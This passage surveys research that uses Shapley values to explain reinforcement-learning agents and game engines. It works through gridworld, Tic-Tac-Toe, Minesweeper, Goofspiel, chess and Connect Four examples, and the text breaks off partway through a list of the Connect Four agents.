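An agent makes many decisions in a row, so no single output shows how well it performs. Shapley values can be applied to the probability of a move, to the state-value estimate, or to the return, which is the total reward the agent goes on to collect. Daniel Beechey, Thomas Smith and Özgür Şimşek, at the University of Bath, argue that earlier uses of Shapley values left out the return. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* introduced their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), and *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* extended it.

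### Three games for one state

The players are the features that describe a state, such as the agent's coordinates or the nine squares of a Tic-Tac-Toe board. Let s be the explained state, and let X be a random state from the agent's own experience, so that states it visits often are more likely. For the probability that the policy π chooses action a, the characteristic function is

$$v_{\text{move}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a\mid X)\,\big|\,X_S=s_S\big]$$

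and for the state-value estimate V̂ it is

$$v_{\text{estimate}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(X)\,\big|\,X_S=s_S\big]$$

Both are conditional filling, with the states the agent visits as the data. The third game also needs a modified policy π_S. In the explained state, π_S chooses each action with the probability that the first formula gives, and in every other state it is the original policy. If G is the return, then

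$$v_{\text{return}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_S}\big[G\,\big|\,\text{start in } s\big]$$

Beechey and colleagues call the three targets behaviour, prediction and outcome (called performance in the 2023 paper). The games for the first two only average outputs the agent already produces. In the third game, the agent acts on less information, which can change its results.

Earlier studies ran the SHAP package directly on a policy or a state-value estimate, so missing features were filled in from their marginal distribution. Some of these studies explained policies that output a single numbered move, but averaging move numbers makes no sense. If 1 stands for North, 2 for East and 3 for South, the average of North and South is East. SVERL avoids this by dividing the probability of each move among the features. *ReShap* (2026), a method for explaining policies with many possible actions, does the same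 for policies that output probabilities.

### A coordinate that changes only the estimate

The first gridworld in the 2023 paper has two columns and three rows. The agent starts in one of the two bottom squares, states 1 and 2. States 3 and 4 are above them, and both squares in the top row are goals. Every move gives a reward of −1 and reaching a goal adds 10, so the return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the middle row. North is the best move everywhere, and the agent spends equal time in all four states.

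Suppose we divide the estimated value of moving North in state 1, where both coordinates equal 1.

| Coordinates present | Matching states | Average estimate | Actual return from state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8.5 | 8 |
| x | 1, 3 | 8.5 | 8 |
| y | 1, 2 | 8 | 8 |
| x and y | 1 | 8 | 8 |

The y coordinate changes the value estimate by 8 − 8.5 = −0.5 whether it is added first or second, so its Shapley value is −0.5 and x's is 0. But the agent goes North whichever coordinates it observes, so hiding y wouldn't change its move or its return. Both coordinates therefore have Shapley values of 0 in the return game.

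The −0.5 correctly describes a change in a forecast, because someone who learns that the agent is in the bottom row should lower their expectation by half a point. It does not show that the y coordinate hurts the agent. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues dismissed such scores as having no meaningful relation to performance or behaviour. By 2025 they accepted that prediction was worth explaining in its own right, provided nobody confuses it with performance or behaviour.

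In some tasks, the estimate's scores agree with good decisions. Beechey and colleagues describe a dice game in which the agent may re-roll either die, both or neither. After each action the game ends with probability 1/2, paying 1 if the dice total 10 or more. With a 3 and a 6, the 3 scores −0.22 and the 6 scores +0.23. Over every possible roll, a die has a negative score exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. The gridworld example is a reason not to treat negative scores as advice about what to change in general.

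### A forced block and a free choice

In one Tic-Tac-Toe example, the agent plays X against an opponent that never makes a mistake. The opponent threatens to complete a line, and the agent must block in the bottom-centre square or lose. A loss is worth −1 and a draw 0. An optimal agent always draws against this opponent, so its state-value estimate is 0 in every position it meets. Every coalition of squares therefore has the value 0, and all nine squares get a Shapley value of 0, including the two with the opponent's threatening marks.

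These zeros come from an output that never varies, not from contributions that cancel, as the energy tariff's did.

The return game gives the opponent's two squares the highest scores. When those squares are hidden, the agent mixes in moves it would make in other positions and sometimes fails to block. When the whole board is visible, its return is 0, so the nine scores add up to its probability of losing from this position with the whole board hidden.

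A road-sign example shows how the three targets differ. A self-driving car passes two junctions, each with a sign. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. The car follows the arrows. Each turn gives a reward of −1 and arriving gives 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. At the first junction, turning left would also lead to the destination, by a route of the same length. At the second, a wrong turn ends the trip with a return of −1.

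| Output to divide | First junction: direction | First junction: distance | Second junction: direction | Second junction: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| State-value estimate | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Return | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The first sign determines which way the car turns but has no effect on its return. At the second junction, a car without the sign turns at random and gets an average return of (9 − 1)/2 = 4. Either part of the sign is enough to raise the return to 9, so each part gets half of the difference of 5.

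The car uses only the arrow, but the distance gets half the credit. This happens because conditional filling can credit unused features, and 10 miles always comes with a right arrow in the two states the car visits. For the turn, marginal filling would give the arrow 0.5 and the distance 0. For the return at the second junction, it would give the arrow 5 and the distance 0. Beechey and colleagues still prefer conditional filling because it avoids impossible states, such as a right arrow with 2 miles. They add that neural networks seldom ignore a feature completely, though this car does ignore the distance.

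### Recomputing behaviour step by step

The 2025 paper works through the return game in a gridworld with five states. State 2 is to the right of state 1, and the agent starts in either with equal probability. There is no square directly above state 1, so from there it has to go East to state 2, and then North through states 3 and 4 to the goal. An invalid move costs 1 and leaves the agent where it is. The calculation for state 1 has four steps:

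1. Count the agent's visits. It is in state 1 for 1/7 of its moves and in states 2, 3 and 4 for 2/7 each. It never visits the fifth state.
2. For each coalition, average the policy over the matching states. With no coordinates, the agent goes North with probability 6/7 and East with probability 1/7. With y alone, it could be in state 1 or 2, so it goes North with probability 2/3. With x alone, it can only be in state 1, so it goes East.
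3. Use these probabilities whenever the agent is in state 1, and its normal policy elsewhere. With no coordinates it wastes six moves on average before it happens to go East, and its return falls from 6 to 0. With y alone it wastes two and earns 4.
4. Apply the Shapley formula. The x coordinate scores [(6 − 0) + (6 − 4)]/2 = 4, and y scores [(4 − 0) + (6 − 6)]/2 = 2.

In state 2 the right move is North. The return is 6.83 with no coordinates and 7 with x alone. With y alone it is 6.5, lower than with no coordinates, because y suggests that the agent might be in state 1, where East is right. The Shapley values are therefore 1/3 for x and −1/6 for y.

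In the 2023 paper's third gridworld, features rank differently in the scores for moves than in the scores for return. In one state, x adds more than y to the probability of the best move, but x also makes the worst move more likely, so the two contribute equally to the return. This can't be seen from the scores for the chosen move alone.

### Where the features are missing

The return game hides features at every visit to the explained state and in no other state. Beechey and colleagues chose this rule so that any change in the return comes from information in that one state. Other rules are also reasonable, and the table shows how much the choice affects the scores for state 1 of the five-state gridworld. It compares hiding the features only on the first visit to state 1, on every visit to state 1, and in every state.

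| Where features are missing | Return with neither | With x | With y | With both | Score of x | Score of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visit to state 1 only | 5.14 | 6 | 5.33 | 6 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Every visit to state 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Every state | −0.5 | 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 2 |

Under the paper's rule, x matters twice as much as y, but if the agent loses its coordinates for a single move, x matters eight times as much. Most of the larger scores come from the agent repeatedly walking into the wall, because it has no memory of its failed moves North.

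The last row shows the 2023 paper's global version, which averages such scores over the states the agent visits. For this grid, the averages are 0.86 for x and 0.36 for y. Beechey and colleagues report 1.43 and 0.64, which swapping the visit frequencies of states 1 and 2 would give, but x ranks above y in both cases.

Averaging scores over the states an agent visits doesn't work for the other two games, which explain moves and state-value estimates. Every feature's average is exactly zero, because the scores measure departures from an average over the same states. In the first gridworld, for example, y scores −0.5 in the bottom row and +0.5 in the middle row. A user who wants one number per feature for the whole task therefore needs the return game, absolute scores or a different set of states.

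Other researchers have changed what is removed or which outcome is measured. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) studies robots that act on images and instructions, and treats each kind of input in each phase of the task as a player. The method reruns the task for each coalition to show how losing an input early affects later phases and whether the robot recovers. *BXRL* (2026) proposes replacing the return with any measure of behaviour the user cares about.

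### How an agent acts without a feature

When features are missing, SVERL's agent imitates its original policy rather than making the best use of the features that remain. Averaging over matching states gives the action probabilities closest to the original policy, in mean squared error, among all policies that use only the present features. This has the advantage of working for any policy, good or bad. But a competent driver who can't read a sign might slow down or ask someone, while SVERL's car turns left or right as often as it usually does. The return scores therefore measure the loss to an agent that doesn't adapt its behavior to the missing information.

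Beechey and colleagues considered two alternatives. The first is to train a new agent on each subset of features. Training may not converge when the agent can't tell states apart, and if the original agent was poor, a new agent's behaviour is weak evidence of how the original would have behaved. Retraining would also be unsuitable when features are hidden in only one state, since the new agent could learn that missing coordinates always mean state 1. The second alternative is to replace the feature with a special "unknown" value. Unless the agent's training included hidden features, it won't have learned to treat this value as missing information.

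The averaged policy can also include moves that aren't available in the explained state, such as playing in an occupied square. Beechey and colleagues remove these moves and rescale the probabilities of the rest. As a result, an agent still avoids every occupied square on a Tic-Tac-Toe board when the whole board is hidden from it, and no square's Shapley value includes credit for this.

The first road sign's score of zero also assumes that the car drives equally well on unfamiliar routes. Without the sign, the car turns left half the time, onto a route it never normally takes. A trained network might get lost there, and the sign would then receive credit for keeping the car on its usual roads. That credit would reflect a true fact about the agent, but an estimate built only from its usual trips would miss it.

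### Minesweeper and the risk of reading too much into scores

The largest example that Beechey and colleagues could evaluate for all three targets is Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 board with two mines. The 16 squares are the players, and there are about 175,000 states. In two successive positions, the agent opens square (4, 2) and then square (4, 4). In both positions, square (4, 2) has the highest score for the move and for the return.

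In the second position, that square scores high because its number is the only one that fixes the location of the second mine. Several other squares each fix the location of the first mine, and they score much lower because the agent can lose any one of them and still locate that mine. Their low scores don't mean that the first mine is less dangerous. In the first position, square (4, 2) is still closed, and its score probably reflects the agent's need to know that a square is closed before it can tell that it should open it.

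In the explanation of the state-value estimate, by contrast, open squares get positive scores and closed squares get negative ones. More closed squares usually mean more uncertainty and a lower expected return.

In the second position, both squares that hide mines have negative return scores. Beechey and colleagues guessed that knowing these squares are closed makes the agent more likely to open them. They computed scores for the moves to test this, and found that each closed square did raise the probability of the agent opening it. This doesn't fully explain the negative return scores, because the square over the first mine in the first position also raises the probability of its own opening, yet its return score isn't negative. That square raises the probability of the best move by much more.

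People can easily find a plausible explanation for an incorrect attribution, as happened with the Taxi task, in which an agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination. In 2023 Beechey and colleagues reported that the taxi's y coordinate contributed more to the return than its x coordinate, and they explained this by the penalty for trying to pick up a passenger in the wrong place. In 2025 they corrected the result because the two labels had been swapped, and x in fact contributed more than y. They attribute the mistake to looking at a few marginal contributions instead of the average over all coalitions. Ordinary users are likely to explain mislabelled scores in the same way, since even the people who invented the method did so.

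### Estimating the scores with FastSVERL

Exact scores are infeasible to compute for most tasks because each coalition's value is itself an average over all the states. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek introduce FastSVERL, a method that trains neural networks to estimate both the characteristic function and the Shapley values.

The first kind of network estimates the characteristic function. For moves, it takes a state with some features masked and learns to predict the agent's action probabilities. As with the regressions used for conditional filling, its best prediction is the average over matching states, which is v_move(S). Estimates work the same way. (The mask is harmless here because this network, unlike the agent, has met it throughout training.)

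The return is harder to explain because each pair of explained state and coalition defines a separate policy with its own return. FastSVERL trains one network on all these policies, with the current state, the explained state and the coalition as inputs. The training is ordinary reinforcement learning with a neural network, and Beechey and Şimşek have no proof that it converges.

A second kind of network takes a state and predicts the scores of all n features at once. It relies on the fact that the Shapley values minimize

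$$\sum_{S}p(S)\Big[v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big]^2,\qquad p(S)\propto\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

among all scores that add up to v(N) − v(∅), where the sum leaves out the empty and full coalitions. The network's raw scores may not have the right total, so FastSVERL spreads the remaining difference equally over the features.

The main test uses a tiny version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, where exact scores are available. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the move probabilities, the returns and the return scores. With an error just under 0.01, a typical score would still be off by about 0.1, which is large compared with the road-sign scores of 0.25. The score network was less accurate when it learned from an estimated characteristic function than from an exact one, so errors in the first stage carry over into the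 second. In a separate test on grids of up to several dimensions, the training needed to reach a fixed error grew with the number of states but hardly at all with the number of features.

Larger versions of Mastermind have no exact scores to compare with, so Beechey and Şimşek checked only that training stabilized. The table gives the final training loss of the score network.

| Features | States (at least) | Loss for moves | Loss for estimates | Loss for returns |
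|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 0.0013 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 0.0010 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 36 | 280 billion | 0.0019 | 0.17 | 0.76 |

The number of training updates stayed about the same as the game grew, which is encouraging for the amount of compute needed. The losses are little help in judging accuracy, because they measure how well the scores fit an estimated characteristic function, and even perfect scores leave some loss when features interact. The rise in the last column might be due to worse scores or just stronger interactions.

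### Old data and changing agents

FastSVERL needs states sampled in proportion to how often the current agent visits them, but often the only available data come from earlier in training, when the agent behaved differently. Beechey and Şimşek therefore weight each old state by the current policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's. The correct weight would compare how often the two policies visit the state, but those frequencies are unknown. The weight they use is only a rough correction because it ignores the earlier moves that brought the agent to the state.

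In the small Mastermind game, the weights reduced the error, but not to the level reached with fresh data. In a gridworld, the raw weights gave worse results than no weights and helped only after they were rescaled within each batch. Weighting can't correct for states that the old agents never visited.

An agent that keeps learning poses a related problem, since an earlier explanation may describe a policy the agent no longer follows. Beechey and Şimşek tried training the explanation networks alongside the agent. With one or two explanation updates per agent update, the error jumped when the agent was improving fastest. With 10 or 50, it stayed fairly low. Without the extra updates, then, the explanations are least reliable when a developer might most want to know what the agent has just learned.

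Another method explains moves and value estimates with less computation. It picks one random state from the agent's records that matches the present features and uses the agent's output there, instead of training a network for the characteristic function. The samples are noisy but correct on average. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training and gave scores as accurate as those from the exact characteristic function. The method saves little for returns, because most of the computation there goes to other steps. It also needs matching states, which are hard to find when features are continuous, as with the diabetes patients.

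*EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) uses a single network both to choose the agent's moves and to supply the agent's outputs for partial states. It also divides a fourth quantity among the features, the agent's uncertainty. It splits the variance of the return into a part caused by missing features and a part caused by chance in the environment. In Tic-Tac-Toe and Minesweeper, its explanations of the expected return and its uncertainty were more accurate than those of the other methods tested.

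### Features of a game and features of a strategy

The value of information to a player who adapts to losing it depends more on the game than on any one agent. Fujii (2023), in *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values*, measures this value for two-player zero-sum games. For each coalition of features S, Fujii hides the features outside S from player A for the whole game and leaves player B fully informed. An algorithm then solves the altered game from scratch, and v(S) is player A's expected payoff when both players use their best strategies.

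In Fujii's game, extra information can't hurt a player who re-plans, because the player can always ignore it. Fujii relies on a theorem for this, which holds only if the opponent's information stays complete. So y could not get a negative score there, as it did in the five-state gridworld, unless the solution contained errors. The gridworld score was negative because of SVERL's rule for how the agent acts, not because knowing y is harmful in itself.

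The test case is Goofspiel, a card game. Each contestant holds cards 1 to 5, and a third set of the same cards forms a shuffled deck. In each round the top card of the deck is turned up in the centre, both contestants play a card at the same time, and the higher card wins the centre card's points. Each contestant always knows their own hand. Fujii solved all 16 versions of the game approximately and obtained these scores:

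| Feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Centre card | 0.298 |
| Cards left in the deck | 0.295 |
| Opponent's remaining cards | 0.096 |
| Difference in points | 0.101 |

The ranking fits the obvious strategy of spending high cards on high centre cards and saving some if more are to come. Simpler measures are less clear. The opponent's cards or the points help a contestant almost not at all on their own, and performance falls by about the same amount whichever of the four features is hidden from an otherwise informed contestant. Fujii sees this as a reason to prefer the Shapley value. The second measure is still more useful to a contestant who wants to know which single feature they can stop tracking, and it shows that the choice makes little difference.

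Fujii's other method explains one strategy in one situation by dividing the probabilities of its moves. In a four-card version of Goofspiel, the contestant holds 1, 2 and 4, the centre card is 3, the deck still contains 1 and 4, and the opponent holds 1, 2 and 3.

| | Play 1 | Play 2 | Play 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with this hand | 32.5% | 35.3% | 32.2% |
| Centre card | −16.3 | +16.1 | +0.2 |
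| Deck | −9.6 | +16.9 | −7.3 |
| Opponent's cards | −6.5 | +12.7 | −6.2 |
| Strategy in this situation | 0.1% | 81.0% | 18.9% |

The difference in points isn't a player here because the other features determine it, and a redundant feature would take a share of the credit. To fill in absent features, Fujii combines the situation with another one in which the contestant holds the same cards. If the combination can't occur in the game, the method uses the average strategy from the first row. This avoids asking for a move in an impossible situation, but some of the contributions in the table then compare a real decision with an average that doesn't correspond to any situation.

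## Removing pieces from a chess position

A chess engine gives each position a score, usually in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), with positive numbers favouring White. The score doesn't show which pieces are responsible for the advantage. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide the score among the pieces on the board. The method explains only the score, not the engine's choice of move or its results.

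### How pieces become players

Every piece except the two kings is a player. To evaluate a coalition, the program removes all players outside it from the board and runs the engine. The baseline is a board with only the kings. The side to move and the castling rights stay the same.

Spinnato converts the centipawn score s into a number between 0 and 1, using a formula from the chess site Lichess:

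$$p(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.00368\,s}}$$

The paper calls p White's probability of winning, but p is closer to an expected result in which a draw counts as half a win. Two bare kings get 0.5, although White can't win that position. A certain draw therefore gets the same value as a sharp position with equal chances.

In Spinnato's first example, White has rooks on e3 and e4 and Black has a queen on c6.

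| Pieces besides the kings | p |
|---|---|
| None | 0.500 |
| Rook e3 | 0.980 |
| Rook e4 | 0.983 |
| Queen | 0.017 |
| Both rooks | 0.997 |
| Rook e3 and queen | 0.283 |
| Rook e4 and queen | 0.277 |
| All three | 0.500 |

Adding the rook on e3 raises p by 0.48 when only the kings are on the board, by 0.014 when the other rook is also there, by 0.266 when the queen is there instead, and by 0.223 when both are there. The rook's score is the average of these increases, weighted by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which is 0.28. The other rook also gets 0.28, and the queen gets −0.56. Spinnato warns that a piece's score is not the effect of removing it, and taking the e3 rook off the full board lowers p by only 0.22.

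The conversion avoids the huge numbers that engines use for forced checkmates and reflects how much a centipawn matters in practice. Lichess points out that losing 300 centipawns is a major blunder in an equal position but makes almost no difference in an already won position. However, the conversion creates interactions between pieces. A knight that adds 300 centipawns to every coalition scores 0.25 if it is the only player, but 0.14 if the other player is a queen that adds 900.

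Spinnato ran Stockfish 17.1 for 5 seconds on the original position and 0.1 seconds on each altered one, with at most 10,000 alterations. The practical limit is about 14 players, whose 16,384 coalitions take roughly five minutes on a laptop. The opening position has 30 players and about a billion coalitions, which would take over three years at 0.1 seconds each. Spinnato suggests structured coalitions as a remedy, and the Owen value would be one way to group the pieces.

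The unequal time limits can also distort the scores. Suppose 5 seconds of search finds a winning combination that 0.1 seconds would miss, and this raises p for the full board by 0.4. The last player to join gets the whole increase, and each player is equally likely to be last. With eight players, each gets an extra 0.05, including Black's pieces and any pawns not involved in the combination.

### Kings and illegal boards

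The kings are on the board in every coalition, so they can't receive any credit. Spinnato illustrates this with a 2015 game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov, in which White's best move is king to g1. White's queen has the largest score, 0.51, and the king has none. The kings' positions still matter, because a rook is worth more when it can attack an exposed king, but the other pieces get all the credit for this.

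Removing pieces can also produce an illegal board, such as one where it is White's turn and Black's king is in check. The program then switches the side to move. If the board is still illegal, the program assigns it a value of 0.5.

The switch has a large effect in one of Spinnato's examples. White is to move and losing, with p = 0.031, and a white pawn on f4 stands between White's rook and Black's king. The pawn scores −0.16, and Spinnato's blog post on the method (2025) explains that without it White is checkmating Black. But removing the pawn leaves Black in check on White's turn, so the program has to give Black the move, which makes the position checkmate. There are nine players, so if checkmate counts as 1, this single board contributes (0.031 − 1)/9 ≈ −0.11 to the pawn's score. The pawn does block the rook, but about two thirds of its negative score comes from a board where White has,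 in effect, already given the check.

The default value of 0.5 can move credit from one piece to another. Suppose White has a queen and a knight against a bare king. White can force checkmate with the queen alone but not with the knight alone, so v(∅) = 0.5, v({Q}) = 1, v({N}) = 0.5 and v({Q, N}) = 1. The queen adds 0.5 whether it joins first or second, and the knight adds nothing, so their Shapley values are 0.5 and 0. Now suppose the program replaces v({Q}) with the default of 0.5. Each piece then adds nothing when it joins first and 0.5 when it joins second, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. The total is still 0.5, so checking the sum wouldn't reveal the error.

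This example is simplified, because a board that stays illegal after the switch normally has both kings in check, which requires attackers of both colours. Equal scores can also be correct. For example, Black is to move with a king on a8, and White has a queen on c7, a knight on b6 and a king far away. The position is checkmate, but without the knight it is stalemate, which is a draw, so 0.5 is the correct value for v({Q}). A reader who sees only the two scores of 0.25 can't tell which case produced them.

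Spinnato doesn't report how often the program used the switch or the default. In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea of the frequency for single removals. They collected over 12 million piece values with Stockfish 17 and couldn't compute about 1%, either because the board was illegal or because the engine's results varied between runs. They credit their definition of piece value to Spinnato but use leave-one-out, so the values needn't add up to the position's score. In the example with two rooks and a queen, the leave-one-out values would be 0.22, 0.22 and −0.50 on the p scale.

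Many legal coalitions also couldn't arise from the game being explained, so piece scores share marginal filling's reliance on inputs that never occur.

### The trapped rook and other examples

In Spinnato's trapped-rook example, each side has a rook and four pawns, and White is winning with p = 0.975. White's rook contributes 0.56 to White's side, while Black's contributes only 0.32 to Black's. Spinnato attributes the difference to mobility, since pawns hem in Black's rook on b5. But in half of the joining orders, the rook joins before the b6 pawn and can retreat up the file. The trapped rook's score is therefore an average that includes many boards on which it isn't trapped.

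The conversion to p can produce a gap even between equally good rooks. Suppose each rook is worth 500 centipawns to its own side in every coalition, and another white piece is worth 400. White's rook then scores 0.34 and Black's −0.30. The gap in Spinnato's example is much larger, so mobility probably accounts for part of it, but that example doesn't separate the effect of mobility from that of the conversion.

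Two other examples compare a bishop with a knight. In an endgame that White is winning, White's bishop scores 0.36 and Black's knight −0.26. In one that Black is winning, Black's knight scores −0.40 and White's bishop 0.27. Spinnato notes that both results fit what chess players would say. However, in these two examples and the trapped-rook one, the piece with the larger score in magnitude belongs to the winning side. The scores must add up to the engine's evaluation, so the winning side's pieces must score more in total, and even a poor method would often rank the pieces this way. Positions where the losing side has the better piece would be a harder test.

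A plausible score can also mislead. In a puzzle where White has to force checkmate in two moves, White's knight on a7 scores just 0.02, and Spinnato suggests that a solver could ignore it. The solution starts with queen to b4. In the line Spinnato gives, Black's rook then takes the knight, which blocks its own king's escape, and White's rook gives checkmate. If Black's king takes White's rook instead, White's pawn captures on a8 and becomes a second knight, which is checkmate only because the first knight guards c6 and c8. The low score is reasonable as a measure of the knight's effect on the evaluation, since White would be winning without it, but the knight matters to the solution.

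Examples like these can show that the scores are plausible to someone who knows chess. To show that the scores are accurate, researchers would have to test predictions based on them, using positions they hadn't hand-picked. Spinnato also acknowledges that the paper has no controlled study with human learners.

*Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) tested explanation methods in Breakthrough, a game with only pawns in which the first player to reach the far row wins. An agent trained by self-play continued from 10,000 positions, with and without the piece that each method ranked highest or lowest. In positions that the agent rated as even, the side to move won 51% of games, compared with 38% without its highest-ranked piece by Shapley score and 58% without its lowest-ranked piece.

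Leave-one-out was better at finding a single damaging removal, which cut the win rate to 31%. But when Pálsson removed pieces one after another, starting with the least important, the Shapley and LIME rankings preserved winning positions best, and leave-one-out did notably worse. This is evidence that Shapley scores can rank pieces usefully. The results don't transfer directly to chess, because Breakthrough has no kings and a board usually stays legal when a piece is removed.

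In *Check Mate*, Mücke and Pfahler (2022) built a chess test set of 30 million positions. They trained a network to recognise check and checkmate, and marked the pieces whose removal would undo each checkmate. In one example, four explanation methods highlighted the king and the attacking queen but gave little weight to two pawns essential to the mate. Mücke and Pfahler didn't test a Shapley method. On checkmates, the leave-one-out scores correlated almost perfectly with the marked pieces, but this was partly guaranteed, since the marks also came from removing one piece at a time.

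### The engine and its network

Spinnato also compares Stockfish with Leela Chess Zero, an engine trained by self-play, on a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero.

| | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| p for the position | 0.906 | 0.671 |
| White's rook on f6 | +0.41 | +0.35 |
| Black's queen on h8 | −0.30 | −0.35 |

Stockfish gives the rook clearly more weight than the queen, while Leela gives them equal weight. With 16 players there are 65,536 coalitions, and the program evaluated at most 10,000 boards. Spinnato gives no error estimates, so sampling could account for some of the differences of 0.05 and 0.06 between the engines. The comparison also assumes that a centipawn means the same thing in both engines.

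Even exact scores would describe the whole engine, not just its trained network. Both engines search through possible continuations and use a network to evaluate the positions they reach. Removing a piece changes both which positions the search reaches and the network's output for each one. For example, a knight might score highly because the search finds a five-move combination that uses it, even if the network's output for the original board hardly depends on the knight. To find out what the network has learned, researchers have to run it without search.

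Pálsson and Yngvi Björnsson did this with Stockfish 14.1, which had both a neural network and an older evaluation formula written by hand. The players in their Shapley calculation were 13 concepts from the older formula, such as material and king safety. They used linear models to predict the network's and the formula's evaluations of 100,000 positions from these concepts. The payoff was R², as in the early uses of Shapley values in regression.

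| Concept | Network | Hand-written formula |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable (adjusts for endings that are hard to win) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Total for all 13 | 0.749 | 1.000 |

The hand-written formula is the sum of its concepts, so they account for all of its variation. According to these scores, the same concepts account for about three quarters of the network's variation, though Pálsson elsewhere says about half. Unlike piece scores, concept scores can cover king safety and show how an evaluation works across many positions, but they can't show how much king safety matters on a particular board. A low score could mean that the network gives king safety little weight or that it measures king safety differently from the hand-written formula.

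### Explaining a particular move

Piece scores for an evaluation can't show why an engine prefers one move to another. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, address this with SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution). It uses Q(s, a), the agent's estimate of its reward if it makes move a in state s. For the chosen move â, the method first calculates

$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

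and then takes off one piece and measures how far P falls. Call this drop Δp. A second quantity, K = 1/(1 + D), is close to 1 if the removal hardly changes how the other moves compare with one another. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The piece's score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{score}=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

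Suppose the chosen move has an estimate of 2 and the two alternatives each have 0. Removing White's queen lowers all three estimates by 1.5, so P doesn't change and the queen scores 0. Removing a knight that protects the moving piece lowers only the chosen move's estimate, to 0. P falls from 0.79 to 0.33, K is 1 and the knight scores 0.62. If we looked only at the best available estimate, the loss would be 1.5 for the queen and 2 for the knight, and the two pieces would seem similarly important.

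Puri and colleagues tested SARFA on forty chess players with fifteen puzzles. The players solved 72% of the puzzles when SARFA highlighted the important pieces and 57% with no highlighting. With highlights from two earlier methods, they solved 41% and 25%, so a poor explanation can leave players worse off than no explanation. Three experts also marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA ranked a marked piece above an unmarked one about 92% of the time. These tests show that the highlights are useful and agree with expert judgement, but not that the engine relied on the highlighted pieces.

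SARFA can't score kings or empty squares either. It removes only one piece at a time, so two pieces that protect the same square may both get low scores, as in the "1 OR 1" example. Puri and colleagues suggest removing several pieces together as future work.

Researchers can also look inside the network. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) study a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without search. They approximate its layers with simpler ones in which only a few components are active at a time. They then switch components off or copy their activity to other squares, and measure how the move probabilities change.

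In one position, White can give checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The checkmate depends on White's bishop on d3, which also attacks h7. When Lin and colleagues cut the connections that carry this information from d3 to h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 23.4%. A stronger intervention on the same components reduced it to 0.7%. When they altered another component so that Black's rook appeared to defend h7, the probability fell to 9.3%.

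Taking White's pawn off g2 raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. A removal score could show this effect, but not how the pawn produces it. Switching off only the component that detects the pawn raised the probability to 90.6% and reduced the activity of a later component that responds to queen exchanges. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence in this position.

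This is a detailed account of one position in one network, and Lin and colleagues couldn't interpret some of the components they found. It also explains only how the network behaves without search. An engine that searched just one move ahead would find the checkmate, whatever probability its network gave the move.

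## A Connect Four agent trained with hidden piece colours

Taking a piece off a chessboard can leave a position that no game could produce. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by hiding part of the position from the agent throughout its training, so that it learns to play with partial information. The value of a coalition is then the network's output when given only the features in that coalition, so the method needs no substitutes for the absent features.

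The paper illustrates the danger of invented inputs with an image classifier. An algorithm searched a photograph of a bird for the smallest set of pixels that would keep the label "bird" when random values replaced all the others. The pixels it chose formed the outline of a second bird's head, which wasn't in the photograph. The classifier reacted to the shape of the selection. Tests that obscure parts of an image would rate this selection highly, although it doesn't show what the classifier used in the original.

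### Hiding colours but not pieces

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping coloured pieces into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. The network receives the board as three grids of zeros and ones.

| Square | Red grid | Blue grid | Open grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red piece | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue piece | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Open square | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Piece of hidden colour | 0 | 0 | 0 |

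The open grid is redundant when all the colours are visible. When a colour is hidden, the grid still shows that the square is taken, but not by which side, so the agent can see which columns are full and choose a legal move. The same approach would work for Go and Hex, but not for chess or checkers, where the legal moves depend on the colour and type of each piece.

The players in the Shapley calculation are the colours of the pieces on the board. These colours aren't independent, because the two sides take turns, so their piece counts are equal or differ by one. An agent that counted the pieces could always work out a single hidden colour from the others, so leave-one-out would give every piece a score of zero for that agent. A network may not have learned to count this way, but hiding a colour doesn't always remove the information.

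The agents learned by playing against themselves. On each turn, the training program drew a fraction at random between zero and a fixed maximum, and hid that share of the colours, rounded down. Wäldchen and colleagues trained three agents:

- FI always saw the full board.
- PI-50 had up to 50% of the colours hidden.
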